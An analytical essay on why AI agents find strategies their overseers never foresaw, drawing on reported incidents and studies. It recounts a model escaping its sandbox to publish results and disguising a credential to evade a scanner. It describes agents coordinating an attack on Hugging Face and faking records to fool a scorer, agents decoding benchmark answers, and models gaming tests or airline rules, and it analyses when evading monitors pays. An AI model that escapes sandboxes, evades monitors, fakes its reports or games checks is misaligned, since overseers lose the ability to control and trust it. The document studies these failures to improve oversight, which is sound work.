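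The formal statement can also differ from what its author meant. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Suppose someone wants a design in which two quantities, a and b, are equal, and gives an agent the requirement a − b = 0. In ordinary arithmetic that means a = b, but for Lean's natural numbers it means only that a is no larger than b. The agent could set a to 0 and b to 5 and supply a valid proof that the design meets the requirement.

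## Cases from agents that use tools

An agent with tools can do more damage than a graphics-chip program that skips its arithmetic, which only spoils a benchmark. The agent works on software that other people use, and it can send messages, change bookings and publish files. Its overseer can't restore everything to its earlier state afterwards, as Murphy could by rewinding a Nintendo game.

Such an agent also has far more strategies available. Murphy's program could press eight buttons, whereas an agent with a command line can run any program on its machine and try to reach other machines. It also gets instructions from more places, since the documents it reads may contain instructions to do things its overseer has ruled out. In a run that lasts for days, the agent has time to try things it would never get to in a shorter run, and it may lose track of what someone told it at the start.

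In the cases below, it helps to distinguish what the overseers expected from what they had told the agent. If they expected it to refrain from something but never said so, the specification had a gap. If they did say so, they were relying on the agent to obey or on a technical barrier to stop it. Most of these accounts come from the companies that built the models, and those companies chose what to publish.

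### An hour at a blocked step

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when staff used an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, the company had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart.

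Staff tried the model on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a significantly better schedule for shrinking the adjustments that training makes at each step. Staff had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. But the contest's instructions are to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those. It was working in a sandbox, an environment meant to block access to the outside. The model took an hour to find a weakness in the sandbox, then posted the result publicly.

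OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record entries cite it, and they cut the number of steps from 3,030 to 2,890. One of the six came from Claude Opus 4.7, a rival company's model that the firm Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest. Claude used the method and credited OpenAI's model.

Earlier models had not got out of the sandbox. According to OpenAI, they were less persistent and gave up on the GitHub part. That wording suggests that they too had tried to follow the contest's instructions. If so, they had made the same mistake about whose instructions counted, but it did no harm because they stopped when something blocked them.

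The overseers had told the model what to do, so the specification had no gap on this point. A contest's web page is not among the sources of instructions that OpenAI's Model Spec ranks. The overseers misjudged how well the sandbox would enforce the rule if the model ignored it. They meant the sandbox as a hard barrier and had seen model after model stop at its edge, but it only slowed an agent willing to keep looking for a way out.

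A competent engineer might also find such a weakness in an hour, so effort is a poor explanation of why a person would have behaved differently. But the engineer would know that her employer wanted the result kept inside the company, and she would ask somebody if the two sets of instructions confused her.

In another case, OpenAI asked the model to solve a problem, and the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private. It tried to retrieve them from the system that ran the evaluation. A security scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a login credential, so the model disguised the credential and tried again. It told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner. OpenAI concludes that each step can look acceptable by itself even when the whole sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. The scanner's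 designers had expected credentials to turn up by accident, or at least in recognisable form, and seem not to have planned for an agent that would use a block to work out what to change.

OpenAI's existing evaluations missed all this partly because they suited models that worked for shorter periods. Suppose a persistent agent has a 1 in 60 chance of escaping its sandbox in each minute it spends trying. It would escape about 15% of the time in a ten-minute test, but more than 99.9% of the time in an eight-hour run. An agent that stops at the first refusal would pass both tests, even if the sandbox were weak. Years of clean results from such agents would therefore be weak evidence that the sandbox could hold a more persistent one.

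Many safety controls on AI assistants check each action separately, blocking some and asking the user to approve others. This works for an assistant that takes three steps and reports back, but an agent that takes thousands of steps can learn from each refusal what the approval system doesn't detect.

OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new evaluations based on the incidents and added a monitor that follows the whole run. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to let the work continue. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and trained this one to remember them better. This matters for any specification given in words, because an instruction the agent has forgotten no longer guides it, even though the overseer can still see the instruction.

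To test the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, though OpenAI gives no figures. It judged all the misses to be of low severity. In one, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran. The low rating is reasonable if OpenAI gave it because only one machine was at risk, but less reasonable if OpenAI gave it because the command timed out.

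### An airline that doesn't allow changes

The airline case is harder to judge because the agent broke no barrier and did nothing forbidden. In τ²-bench, a test from the software company Sierra, an agent serves simulated customers under a written company policy. In the airline part of the test, the policy bars flight changes on basic economy tickets, the cheapest kind, and Sierra expected the agent to refuse when a customer asked for one.

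Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes tests of the model, reports that the model often found ways to change flights for basic economy passengers, although the airline's policy didn't let them do this directly. The policy let every passenger change cabin while keeping the same flights, and let passengers in higher cabins change their flights. So Opus 4.5 would upgrade the customer, change the flight, and could then move the customer back down. At other times it cancelled the booking and made a new one, reasoning that this was not a "modification". Nobody had told it to look for such workarounds. It seemed to be moved by the customers' troubles, and when one had to rebook after a death in the family, its reasoning included "This is heartbreaking".

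The test marked these answers as failures, but Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* presents the upgrade as an "insightful (and legitimate)" solution and the kind of creative problem solving that customers had praised. The system card describes the same behaviour as following the letter of the instructions but not their spirit, and as a way to reach an outcome that the policy was meant to prevent. The announcement acknowledges that finding clever ways around constraints could count as reward hacking in other contexts.

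There is a good case for calling this good service. The policy names basic economy among the tickets whose holders can change cabin, so the imagined airline chose to allow it. Airlines forbid changes on their cheapest tickets largely so that people who want flexibility will pay for it, and this customer does pay. If a basic economy seat costs $200 and an economy seat $280, a customer who upgrades and then changes her flight has paid $280 for an economy ticket and its flexibility, only later than usual. A bereaved caller would probably be grateful to a human clerk who suggested this.

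The case for calling it a loophole is strongest when the agent moves the customer back down. If the airline refunds the $80 difference, she ends up with a basic economy ticket on a different flight at no extra charge, which is what the rule forbids. The rule would then apply only to people who didn't know the trick. Cancelling and rebooking also depends on the refund. If the customer loses her old fare and pays for a new ticket, the airline has no complaint, since anybody can buy a second ticket. If she gets a refund that the rules did not owe her, the agent has given away the airline's money.

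The upgrade therefore looks like good service if the customer keeps it and pays for it, but like a loophole if the agent reverses it as soon as it has served its purpose. The model's reasoning, as Anthropic quotes it, doesn't depend on this difference. The model noted that the upgrade would cost more, but concluded that the plan was fine because it was "a legitimate path within the policy".

The number of customers matters too. A clerk who finds the route once, for someone in distress, makes an exception that costs the airline little. An agent that answers every call and finds the route every time in effect changes the fare rules. The airline might have been relying on most clerks not knowing the trick or not bothering with it, which would be an effort assumption. But the people who wrote the test appear not to have thought of the sequence, which takes only a few easy steps.

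Asking whether the overseers would want to change the specification helped with the games, but it doesn't settle this case, because the airline is fictional and can't be asked whether it would have welcomed the $80. Only the test's designers can speak for it, and they left two conflicting instructions. The policy that the model could read permitted the upgrade, but the marking scheme, which it couldn't read, required a refusal. Opus 4.5 lost marks by following the policy closely, so it can hardly have been gaming the score.

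Anthropic fixed the loopholes and several other faults in the tasks and their marking, and sent the changes to Sierra. In the original version, Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70%. In the corrected version, they scored 87.8% and 77.4%. The other corrections also mattered, so the loopholes can't account for the whole difference, but the original test was still a bad way to compare models that might find a strategy its designers had missed. Anthropic advises against using it for that purpose.

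Opus 4.5 also stopped using the loopholes once the policy stated that its aim was to prevent any path to a modification, not only a direct one. So the model would follow the rule's purpose when that purpose was spelled out. This is encouraging, but the person who added the sentence had already seen the loopholes used. An airline with a hundred pages of policy would have to state the purpose of every rule, including the many that nobody has tried to get around yet.

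### Recognising the test

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. An agent gets tools for searching and reading web pages, and a limit on how much text it may process. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports runs of up to 10 million tokens, the pieces of words that language models read and write. The model didn't reach its limit on most questions, but on the hardest ones it did noticeably better with 10 million tokens than with 1 million.

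A model that can keep searching that long may also find things it wasn't supposed to. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) summarises a separate account by Anthropic, in which Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out from the question which benchmark it was taking, looked for the answers online, and tried to decode them. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failures, in independent runs.

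The answers were in coded form, which keeps them out of ordinary search results and stops people from coming across them by accident. This protects them well from a person who is just trying to answer a question. She would have to suspect that the question came from a test, work out which one, find its files and decode them, all for one obscure fact. A person might recognise a test question, since students do look up exam questions online, but few would carry out the remaining steps instead of going back to searching or giving up.

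BrowseComp is a better example of an assumption about effort than the other cases here, because encoding the answers made them harder to get but not impossible. An agent with millions of tokens left can do the extra work. If each step had been as tiring for the agent as for a person, the encoding would probably have been enough to stop it.

Anthropic had foreseen cheating in general. It had blocked certain web pages and used software to check the records of each run for signs of cheating. In March 2026 it announced that an improved version of that software had found 11 unintended solutions in a set-up where one agent directs several others. The original version had missed them, presumably because it looked only for forms of cheating that its developers knew about. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those 11 questions, the model got 8 right, and the overall score fell from 86.81% to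 86.57%.

That drop is too small to matter to anyone choosing a model. The eight correct answers on the second run also show that a model may take a shortcut like this one even when it could have reached the answer honestly. But the score is a poor measure of how wrong the overseers were. They had published an accuracy to two decimal places while the search was using strategies that their checks did not recognise, and they found out only because they looked again with better tools.

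### Five things an investigator got wrong

On 21 July 2026, the day after publishing its account of the long-running model, OpenAI disclosed that agents in its cybersecurity evaluations had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The evaluation, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a particular weakness and asks it to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Their instructions allowed them to use only the specified weakness.

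Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, later listed five things she had been very wrong about beforehand. She had assumed that a few agents had got out separately, or perhaps a small group together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

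She had read that agents were leaving each other notes and thought this might be a garbled account of something routine. The investigators counted more than 70,000 messages and files, sent in less than a week. She had also assumed that the agents wanted the answers to their tasks, but they had quickly found a way to work out the hidden strings. They believed, however, that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the strings, and most went to Hugging Face to learn more about the scorer.

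Another surprise was that agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the other agents. The last was that they put great effort into falsifying the record of their own actions to fool the automated scorer. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, though the ones the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot.

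Cotra assesses AI risks professionally and had read OpenAI's first disclosure, so she knew some of the facts when she tried to picture what had happened. An overseer writing instructions in advance has a harder job. Still, Cotra didn't write the specification, so her surprise doesn't show what OpenAI's staff expected.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed agents using an improvised message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July didn't grasp the board's importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. The staff on call traced it to agents using a message board to move through the network, and decided the evaluation could continue. By then, the people who had looked at the strategy knew about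 it, but they had dismissed it or had no clear way to pass on their concern. Longer lists of strategies that agents might try would not have helped with either problem.

The agents also misjudged their overseers. They attacked another company to get around a check on how they had found the hidden strings, but OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the strings they already had would have passed.

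Many of the agents had impossible tasks. METR reports an estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets could not be broken in the permitted way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. People who can't do a task usually give up eventually, and whoever assembled these tasks could assume that without thinking about it. The agents rarely gave up. But some refused to join in once they understood what the others were doing, and one called it "clearly unethical".

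OpenAI now rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The details of such a reward matter. Let V be the reward for solving a task, s the smaller reward for stopping, and p the chance that a forbidden attempt earns V. If the agent can make the attempt, fail and still collect s, then it loses nothing by trying first, and any p above zero makes the attempt worthwhile. If the attempt forfeits s, it pays only when

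p × V > s.

If s is a fifth of V, the agent would need a better than 1 in 5 chance. The second arrangement requires graders that assess how a model completed a task as well as whether it did, and OpenAI is extending its use of such graders. The arrangement works only to the extent that the graders detect forbidden attempts.

### Complaints from ordinary users

Most trouble with agents is on a much smaller scale. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents that users had posted publicly, mainly on programming and technology sites. A language model sorted them into categories, and one report can belong to several. The most common were these:

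| Category | Share of reports | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Overeagerness | 43% | 1,566 |
| Other misalignment | 43% | 1,555 |
| Destructive actions | 17% | 622 |
| Sycophancy (flattering or agreeing too readily) | 9% | 328 |
| Unauthorised access | 7% | 237 |
| Reward hacking | 6% | 217 |

The website describes these as reports, not verified events. Nobody has checked what the users told the agents to do or whether the agents did what the users described, so we can't tell how many complaints come from gaps in the instructions and how many from agents that ignored them. We also can't calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many sessions were uneventful.

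The collection is more useful for showing the variety of complaints. An essay of the same title divides them into complaints about agents that do too little and agents that do too much. An agent that does too little might disable a failing test and announce that the program works, while one that does too much might get around the permissions a user has set and delete all the files on the computer. The essay calls both reward hacking, which stretches the term considerably, and only 6% of the reports in the collection are labeled that way. An agent that does too much is more like the assistant in OpenAI's Model Spec that empties the desktop when someone asks it to clean up. The user expected the agent to stop where a considerate person would, and probably saw no need to say so.

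The website classifies 79% of the reports in the two mildest grades of harm, meaning no real damage or a loss that users could recover. It rates 121 reports, or 3.4%, as severe, meaning critical or irreversible harm. People are more likely to post about an agent that deleted a year of work than about one that left a stray file behind, so severe cases probably make up a smaller share of all mishaps.

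However, users can only report what they notice. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that it is quite common for models to cheat on very difficult tasks in long-running set-ups, and that they don't make the cheating clear in their output. A user who receives a plausible result after two days has little reason to complain. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a much smaller catalogue, limited to cases where an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. In 25 of its 44 incidents, the agent both went beyond its task and took steps to hide what it had done.

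## Missing assumption or broken rule

The boat in the lagoon broke no rule, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. If most of the trouble comes from agents that ignore their instructions, more imaginative specifications won't help much. The argument so far has five steps:

1. Overseers rule out only the strategies they consider.
2. The strategies they consider reflect human effort and habit.
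3. Agents search beyond those strategies.
4. Some of what agents find there scores well and is unacceptable.
5. So the gap in the specification grows as agents search more.

### Which steps hold

The first premise is false as stated. OpenAI told its agents to use only the weakness specified in each task, which also ruled out attacks nobody had thought of. But overseers can't write a specific rule or build a specific check against a strategy that never occurred to them, so for those strategies they depend on general rules. A general rule works only if the agent interprets it as intended and obeys it, or if something enforces it.

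The evidence for the second premise is indirect, since it comes from people choosing dinners and months. The premise also becomes less true with experience. Anyone who writes tests for coding agents today has probably heard of agents that edit the tests, even if none of their colleagues would do that. It therefore applies best to tricks that nobody has reported yet.

The third premise is plainly true of the agents that learned hide-and-seek from scratch, but less obviously true of language models, which learned from human writing.

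The fourth requires only that such strategies exist, and the boat example shows that they do. It doesn't show how common they are. In their audit, Zhong and colleagues found that 16% of tasks had a checker that models could cheat, but the people who wrote the tasks may have thought of some of those cheats and not bothered to prevent them.

The conclusion needs rewording. The gap in a specification is the same size however long an agent searches, and what grows is the part of it that the agent has reached. Whether this causes more trouble depends on what the agent does next. Let F be the chance that an agent finds an unacceptable strategy that scores well, and U the chance that it uses the strategy once it has found it. The chance of trouble is then

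F × U.

More search can raise F, but the argument has no premise about U. Suppose a new model searches more widely, which raises F from 10% to 40%, while better training cuts U from 50% to 5%. The rate of trouble then falls from 5% to 2%.

### Cheating that the rules forbade

Many incidents involve explicit rules, so a critic can blame the agent's disposition (U) rather than anything the overseers left out. Some of the most useful figures on this come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body.

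In AISI's tests, a model has to find a hidden string by breaking into a simulated computer system, and each task has a defined scope and a set of rules. Published in July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts a shortcut as cheating if it is "out of scope for the task or explicitly disallowed by the rules". Another language model looked for such attempts in the record of each run. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates for five models, with 475 runs each:

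| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, and thinks that training methods matter more. That would mean U varies a good deal between models. But five models from two companies are hardly enough to show a trend. With 475 runs, chance can move a rate by about three percentage points in either direction, so the order of the three OpenAI models means little. The difference between the highest and lowest rates is probably real. The monitor also misses some cheating. AISI warns that more capable models may find methods that are harder to detect, in which case the true rate could rise while the measured rate stays flat.

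The three common kinds of cheating that AISI describes fit the critic's case to different degrees. Attacking a system that isn't the target is nearly always a rule violation, because the task's scope determines what the model may attack. Searching the internet for the solution is a violation if the rules ban outside help, but an omission by the overseers if they left the internet accessible and never mentioned it. The same goes for probing the evaluation software to see whether it leaks the answer. AISI's definition of cheating covers violations and some omissions, so the rates don't separate the two.

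Other cases look more like missing assumptions than broken rules. In tests by NIST, the US standards agency, GPT-5 solved hacking challenges three times by finding the answer or a walkthrough online, and o3 did so once. In another test, agents had to fix real bugs in open-source software. Newer versions already contained the fixes, so an agent that could reach the newer code could copy them.

The critic is probably right about much of AISI's data, but a rule can forbid a strategy that nobody has considered. One task was impossible to solve because AISI had set it up incorrectly. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The task's scope ruled this out, though it is hard to believe that anyone had pictured it. In a case like this, assuming that an agent won't bother to try something affects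 the overseers' defences rather than their rules, because people don't guard against an attack they think nobody would bother to make. AISI had guarded against this one, and the attempt failed.

The models' accounts of their own conduct don't settle the matter. When AISI asked them afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often described it as allowed. AISI thinks some of this may be genuine misunderstanding, which would suggest unclear rules. But in some runs a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

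*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) separates the two explanations better, because it changed the instructions and kept the models the same. Seven coding models faced a test that contradicted their written instructions. Five of them cheated, in 88% of episodes, and the other two, both versions of Claude, followed the instructions. The experimenters then added one sentence stating whether the test or the instructions took priority. No model cheated in the 280 episodes that followed, and in 279 of them the agent left the test failing and reported the conflict.

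The agents that cheated had called the tests "the source of truth" or treated the prohibition as a rule for "the normal case". They did break a rule, but nobody had told them what to do when the rule and a test conflicted. Either a clearer instruction or a different model would have prevented the cheating, so it makes little sense to ask whether the instruction or the model caused it. The experimenters could write the clarifying sentence only because they had created the conflict themselves, and an overseer who hadn't noticed the conflict wouldn't have known to write it.

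The overseer might still learn of a gap from the agent. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares how 44 model versions handle conflicts between instructions and tests. About 83% of the agents that didn't cheat and about 51% of those that cheated mentioned the conflict in their final report, after correction for errors in an automated count. Among agents that didn't cheat, the uncorrected share rose from 55% in versions released before July 2026 to 87% in later ones. An overseer who reads such a report learns of a gap she may never have considered, though sometimes only after the agent has used it.

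### Human ideas, unusual persistence

Another objection concerns F. Language models learned from human writing, so we might expect them to think of, and overlook, roughly the same strategies as people do.

The eight settings that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built give this some support. Most of the shortcuts would be familiar to office workers. A customer-service agent can leave out the rating link when the customer is angry. A sales agent short of its quota can log somebody else's sale as its own. An email assistant can advise its user to ignore a message recommending a rival assistant. A person could easily think of any of these, and the researchers did so in advance, since they built the settings around them.

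Reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raised the rate of gaming in all four pairs of models in that study. But the models used shortcuts people already know about, so the increase can't show that they had begun to search beyond human ideas. Apart from reflecting the models' greater competence, the increase is mainly evidence about U.

The results on thinking time suggest the same thing. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues let six models reason briefly or at length, which for three of them meant about 2,500 or 16,000 tokens. All six gamed the specification more often when they reasoned at length, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error, and every model gamed it less with longer reasoning in at least one setting. The two Claude models gamed it at or near their highest rates with no reasoning. Extra reasoning can do little to uncover a shortcut that is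 already in plain view, so this weak effect doesn't tell us how much a model would benefit from longer reasoning when the shortcut is obscure.

More gaming also doesn't necessarily mean that training has given a model a new aim. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI devised a test for whether reinforcement learning makes a model care about pleasing its grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. An Olmo 3 model also had the smallest rise in gaming of the four pairs, although its starting version had already been trained on reasoning written by models that had been through reinforcement learning. Results from one open model are weak evidence about other models, but they suggest that the effects of this training vary.

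Training may instead change when a model gives up. The essay *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* describes a hypothetical model in training that has run out of legitimate ideas for a coding task. It could tell the user that it is stuck, but many training tasks may have no user, real or simulated, so admitting this would not be rewarded. Developers can add tasks that reward giving up, such as a request to fix a bug in a repository that doesn't exist, but the model discovers almost at once that such a task is impossible. If training includes no tasks that take ten million tokens of work to recognize as impossible, the model can learn that giving up is rewarded only in the first few minutes.

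The essay acknowledges that it has no direct evidence of what these training tasks contain. But if it is right, the objection fails even if models have no ideas that people lack. The sofa shop's customer could also think of asking 5,000 times, but she would get tired, and a model doesn't pick up that tiredness from the text it learned from.

Unusual persistence should show up in long tasks. In early 2026 METR studied the most capable agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of the full study, reports that at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating.

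The 16% figure is a share of successful runs, so it could be this high even if agents cheat no more often on long tasks than on short ones. Suppose agents succeed by cheating in 2% of all runs, whatever the length of the task. On short tasks they also succeed honestly 80% of the time, so cheating accounts for 2 in 82 successes, or about 2%. On long tasks they succeed honestly only 10% of the time, so cheating accounts for 2 in 12, or about 17%. An overseer should still trust an apparent success less when the task was hard.

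Cheating can badly distort measurements. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating. The model also had the highest cheating rate METR had recorded in a publicly tested model, but in AISI's tests GPT-5.4 cheated slightly more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's cheating rate on one set of tasks is evidently a poor guide to its rate on another.

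Agents can also search together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, in which agents could see one another's submissions. When the shared record was empty and agents knew that work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% cheated. The effect of seeing an accepted cheat carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of the agents that had seen one cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing.

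This kind of sharing raises F, as would happen if the sofa shop's customers pooled what their agents learned. Vaid's figures suggest that it also raises U.

### Agents that understand what the overseer meant

A person carrying boxes walks around the vase because she knows what her employer would want. If an agent also knows this and acts on it, overseers don't have to think of every strategy, because the agent will decline the bad ones. U would then be close to zero however high F is.

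The best evidence for this comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a test that the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages each model's cheating rate over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If the models all faced the same scenarios, differences this large must come mostly from the models and not from what the instructions left out.

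One scenario Faisal describes resembles the vase. An agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several teams share. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A considerate colleague would have checked first. GPT-6.2 Astra's score suggests that an agent can behave like that colleague nearly all the time.

Even at a rate of 0.8%, an agent that completed 100 tasks would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once, if the rate held for everyday work and each task were independent. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, so models are unlikely to have trained on them, but its graders might still mistake a cheating strategy they hadn't thought of for honest work.

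An agent can also understand a rule without applying it. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares how models behave when they are ordered to reach a target and when they only have an incentive to reach it. When ordered to reach a billing target, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused to upcode, which means billing for more expensive treatment than patients received. With only a financial incentive, it rewrote the hospital's coding and validation programs so that more cases qualified for the higher payments. When ordered to reach a patient satisfaction target, Qwen3.6-27B reported that it had missed the target. With only an incentive, it raised the lowest scores from the low 80s to the low 90s, and no rule against making up data appeared in its reasoning.

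In these examples, an incentive produced more misconduct than an order. According to the benchmark, an order often draws the model's attention to the conflict between the target and the rule, so the model refuses, while a bare incentive leaves the model to notice the conflict by itself. These selected examples don't measure how common this surprising pattern is, but they show that a model's good answer to an explicit question is weak evidence of what it will do when nobody asks.

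Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, explains why training might produce such a model. Baum considers an agent that earns a reward for completing its mission and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose it succeeds with probability a if it keeps to the rule and b if it breaks it. Success is worth V, the penalty is L, and the monitor catches a violation with probability d. Breaking the rule then earns more on average whenever

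(b − a) × V > d × L.

Suppose breaking the rule raises the chance of success from 20% to 90%, and the penalty is twice the reward. Breaking the rule then raises the agent's expected reward if the monitor catches fewer than 35% of violations. A monitor that catches half of them is therefore enough to deter the agent at first. If the agent gets better at evasion during training, until the monitor catches only a quarter, breaking the rule becomes the better option, although neither the rule nor the agent's understanding of it has changed. On Baum's account, more training can make an agent less safe in this way.

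A safety rule is also evidence of what the people who wrote it care about. An agent told not to use other people's passwords could infer that it shouldn't get into their accounts some other way. Baum argues that when violations are rewarded, training can favour an agent that treats the rule as an obstacle to get around. It can also favour motivated reasoning, in which the agent convinces itself of whatever conclusion leads to reward, even if the reward never directly depends on the reasoning. Separate training in good conduct may not be enough, because an agent that can tell the two kinds of training apart can learn to respect the rules in only one of them.

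People design monitors to catch the violations they have thought of. For a strategy they never considered, d in Baum's inequality may be close to zero, and then almost any improvement in the chance of success makes the strategy worthwhile. Training would thus teach the agent to avoid familiar cheats while still rewarding unfamiliar ones. On this view, the disposition that the critic blames comes partly from what overseers left out of an earlier specification.

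The analysis shows what behaviour reward can favour, but not how reward has affected any particular model. GPT-6.2 Astra presumably went through a lot of reinforcement learning, so its low score is evidence against the claim that such training must make agents cheat. The score would be less reassuring if the model could distinguish Gray Swan's scenarios from real work.

Sometimes there is no clear intention for the agent to grasp. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) repeated an experiment in which the prompt described the task to an earlier Astra model as a test of "your ability to play chess" against the best chess programs. The model used a chess engine in all 20 runs, winning 19 games and drawing one, and never mentioned the engine in its final answer. Hoang then added a file defining "your own ability" as what the model could work out by its own thinking. In five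 further runs, the model read the file, used no engine and lost every game.

A human player would know that an engine is off limits, because chess tournaments have long forbidden outside help. It isn't obvious which tools count as part of a model's ability when the model was trained to use tools. Its failure to mention the engine looks bad, but if it thought the engine was allowed, it might have seen nothing to report. Either way, one definition was enough to change its behaviour. As with the airline's fare rules, the people who wrote the test hadn't decided what they wanted, so the agent couldn't have worked it out by understanding their wishes better.

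### Comparing agents with a sealed list

Nobody seems to have measured how often agents' unacceptable strategies are ones their overseers failed to foresee. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) comes close. It plants shortcuts in command-line tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one, and varies how much the prompt reveals about the shortcut. This tests whether a warning can prevent a cheat that it doesn't describe. But the researcher knows every planted shortcut in advance, so the design can't show how often overseers miss one.

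A study could do this by asking people who write specifications for a living to each write one for a real task, then list every strategy they think an agent might try. For each strategy, they would note whether their rules forbid it and, if not, whether they think anyone would bother with it. The researchers would seal the lists before running any agent, because people who have seen a trick tend to believe they would have thought of it.

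Several models would then attempt each task with budgets of, say, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts. Judges who don't know which model or budget produced a strategy would decide whether it was acceptable. Other judges would compare the unacceptable ones with the list and the rules:

| | The rules forbid it | The rules leave it open |
|---|---|---|
| **On the list** | The agent broke a rule whose purpose the overseer had clearly in mind | The overseer thought of it and dismissed it |
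| **Not on the list** | The agent broke a general rule in a way nobody foresaw | Nobody considered it and nothing ruled it out |

If the five-step argument is right, the share of unacceptable strategies in the bottom row should grow with the number of attempts, and many of them should fall in the right-hand column. If disposition explains nearly everything, most should fall in the left-hand column, and their count should depend far more on the model than on the number of attempts. If understanding is enough to fill the gaps, models that understand the task well should have few strategies in the right-hand column, however many attempts they make.

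To find out how much of this is due to effort, the researchers could penalize some agents for each attempt, with a penalty about equal to the value of the time a person would spend on it. They could also pay people to get the highest score they can on the same tasks. If agents without the penalty use a strategy that neither the penalized agents nor the people use, that would be strong evidence of an assumption about effort.

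Deciding what counts as a match would be hard, because a vague entry like "it might cheat somehow" covers every strategy without predicting a specific one. One workable rule is to count an entry only if a colleague could use it to build a check that catches the strategy. Asking overseers for a list also makes them think harder than usual, so the study would probably underestimate how much they miss in ordinary work.

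It would also need many runs. If agents did something unacceptable in 10% of them, 1,000 runs would yield about 100 incidents. If 20 of those were missing from the list, the true share of missing incidents could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 28%. The range would be wider if many of the incidents were repeats of the same trick.

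## Finding the omitted strategies before deployment

An overseer who has to release an agent next week can't wait for a study with sealed lists. She can ask people what her specification leaves out, or have another agent look for gaps. Asking people takes little effort and tends to bring out strategies that someone had thought of and dismissed. An agent can find strategies that nobody had considered, but then somebody has to check whether each one is a real problem.

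### Imagining that the agent has failed

In a premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein described in 2007, a team imagines before a project starts that the project has already failed. The leader announces the failure, everyone writes down possible reasons, and the team reads them out one at a time, starting with the project manager. For an agent, the leader might announce that it followed every written rule but still did something the team had to apologise for, then ask what it did.

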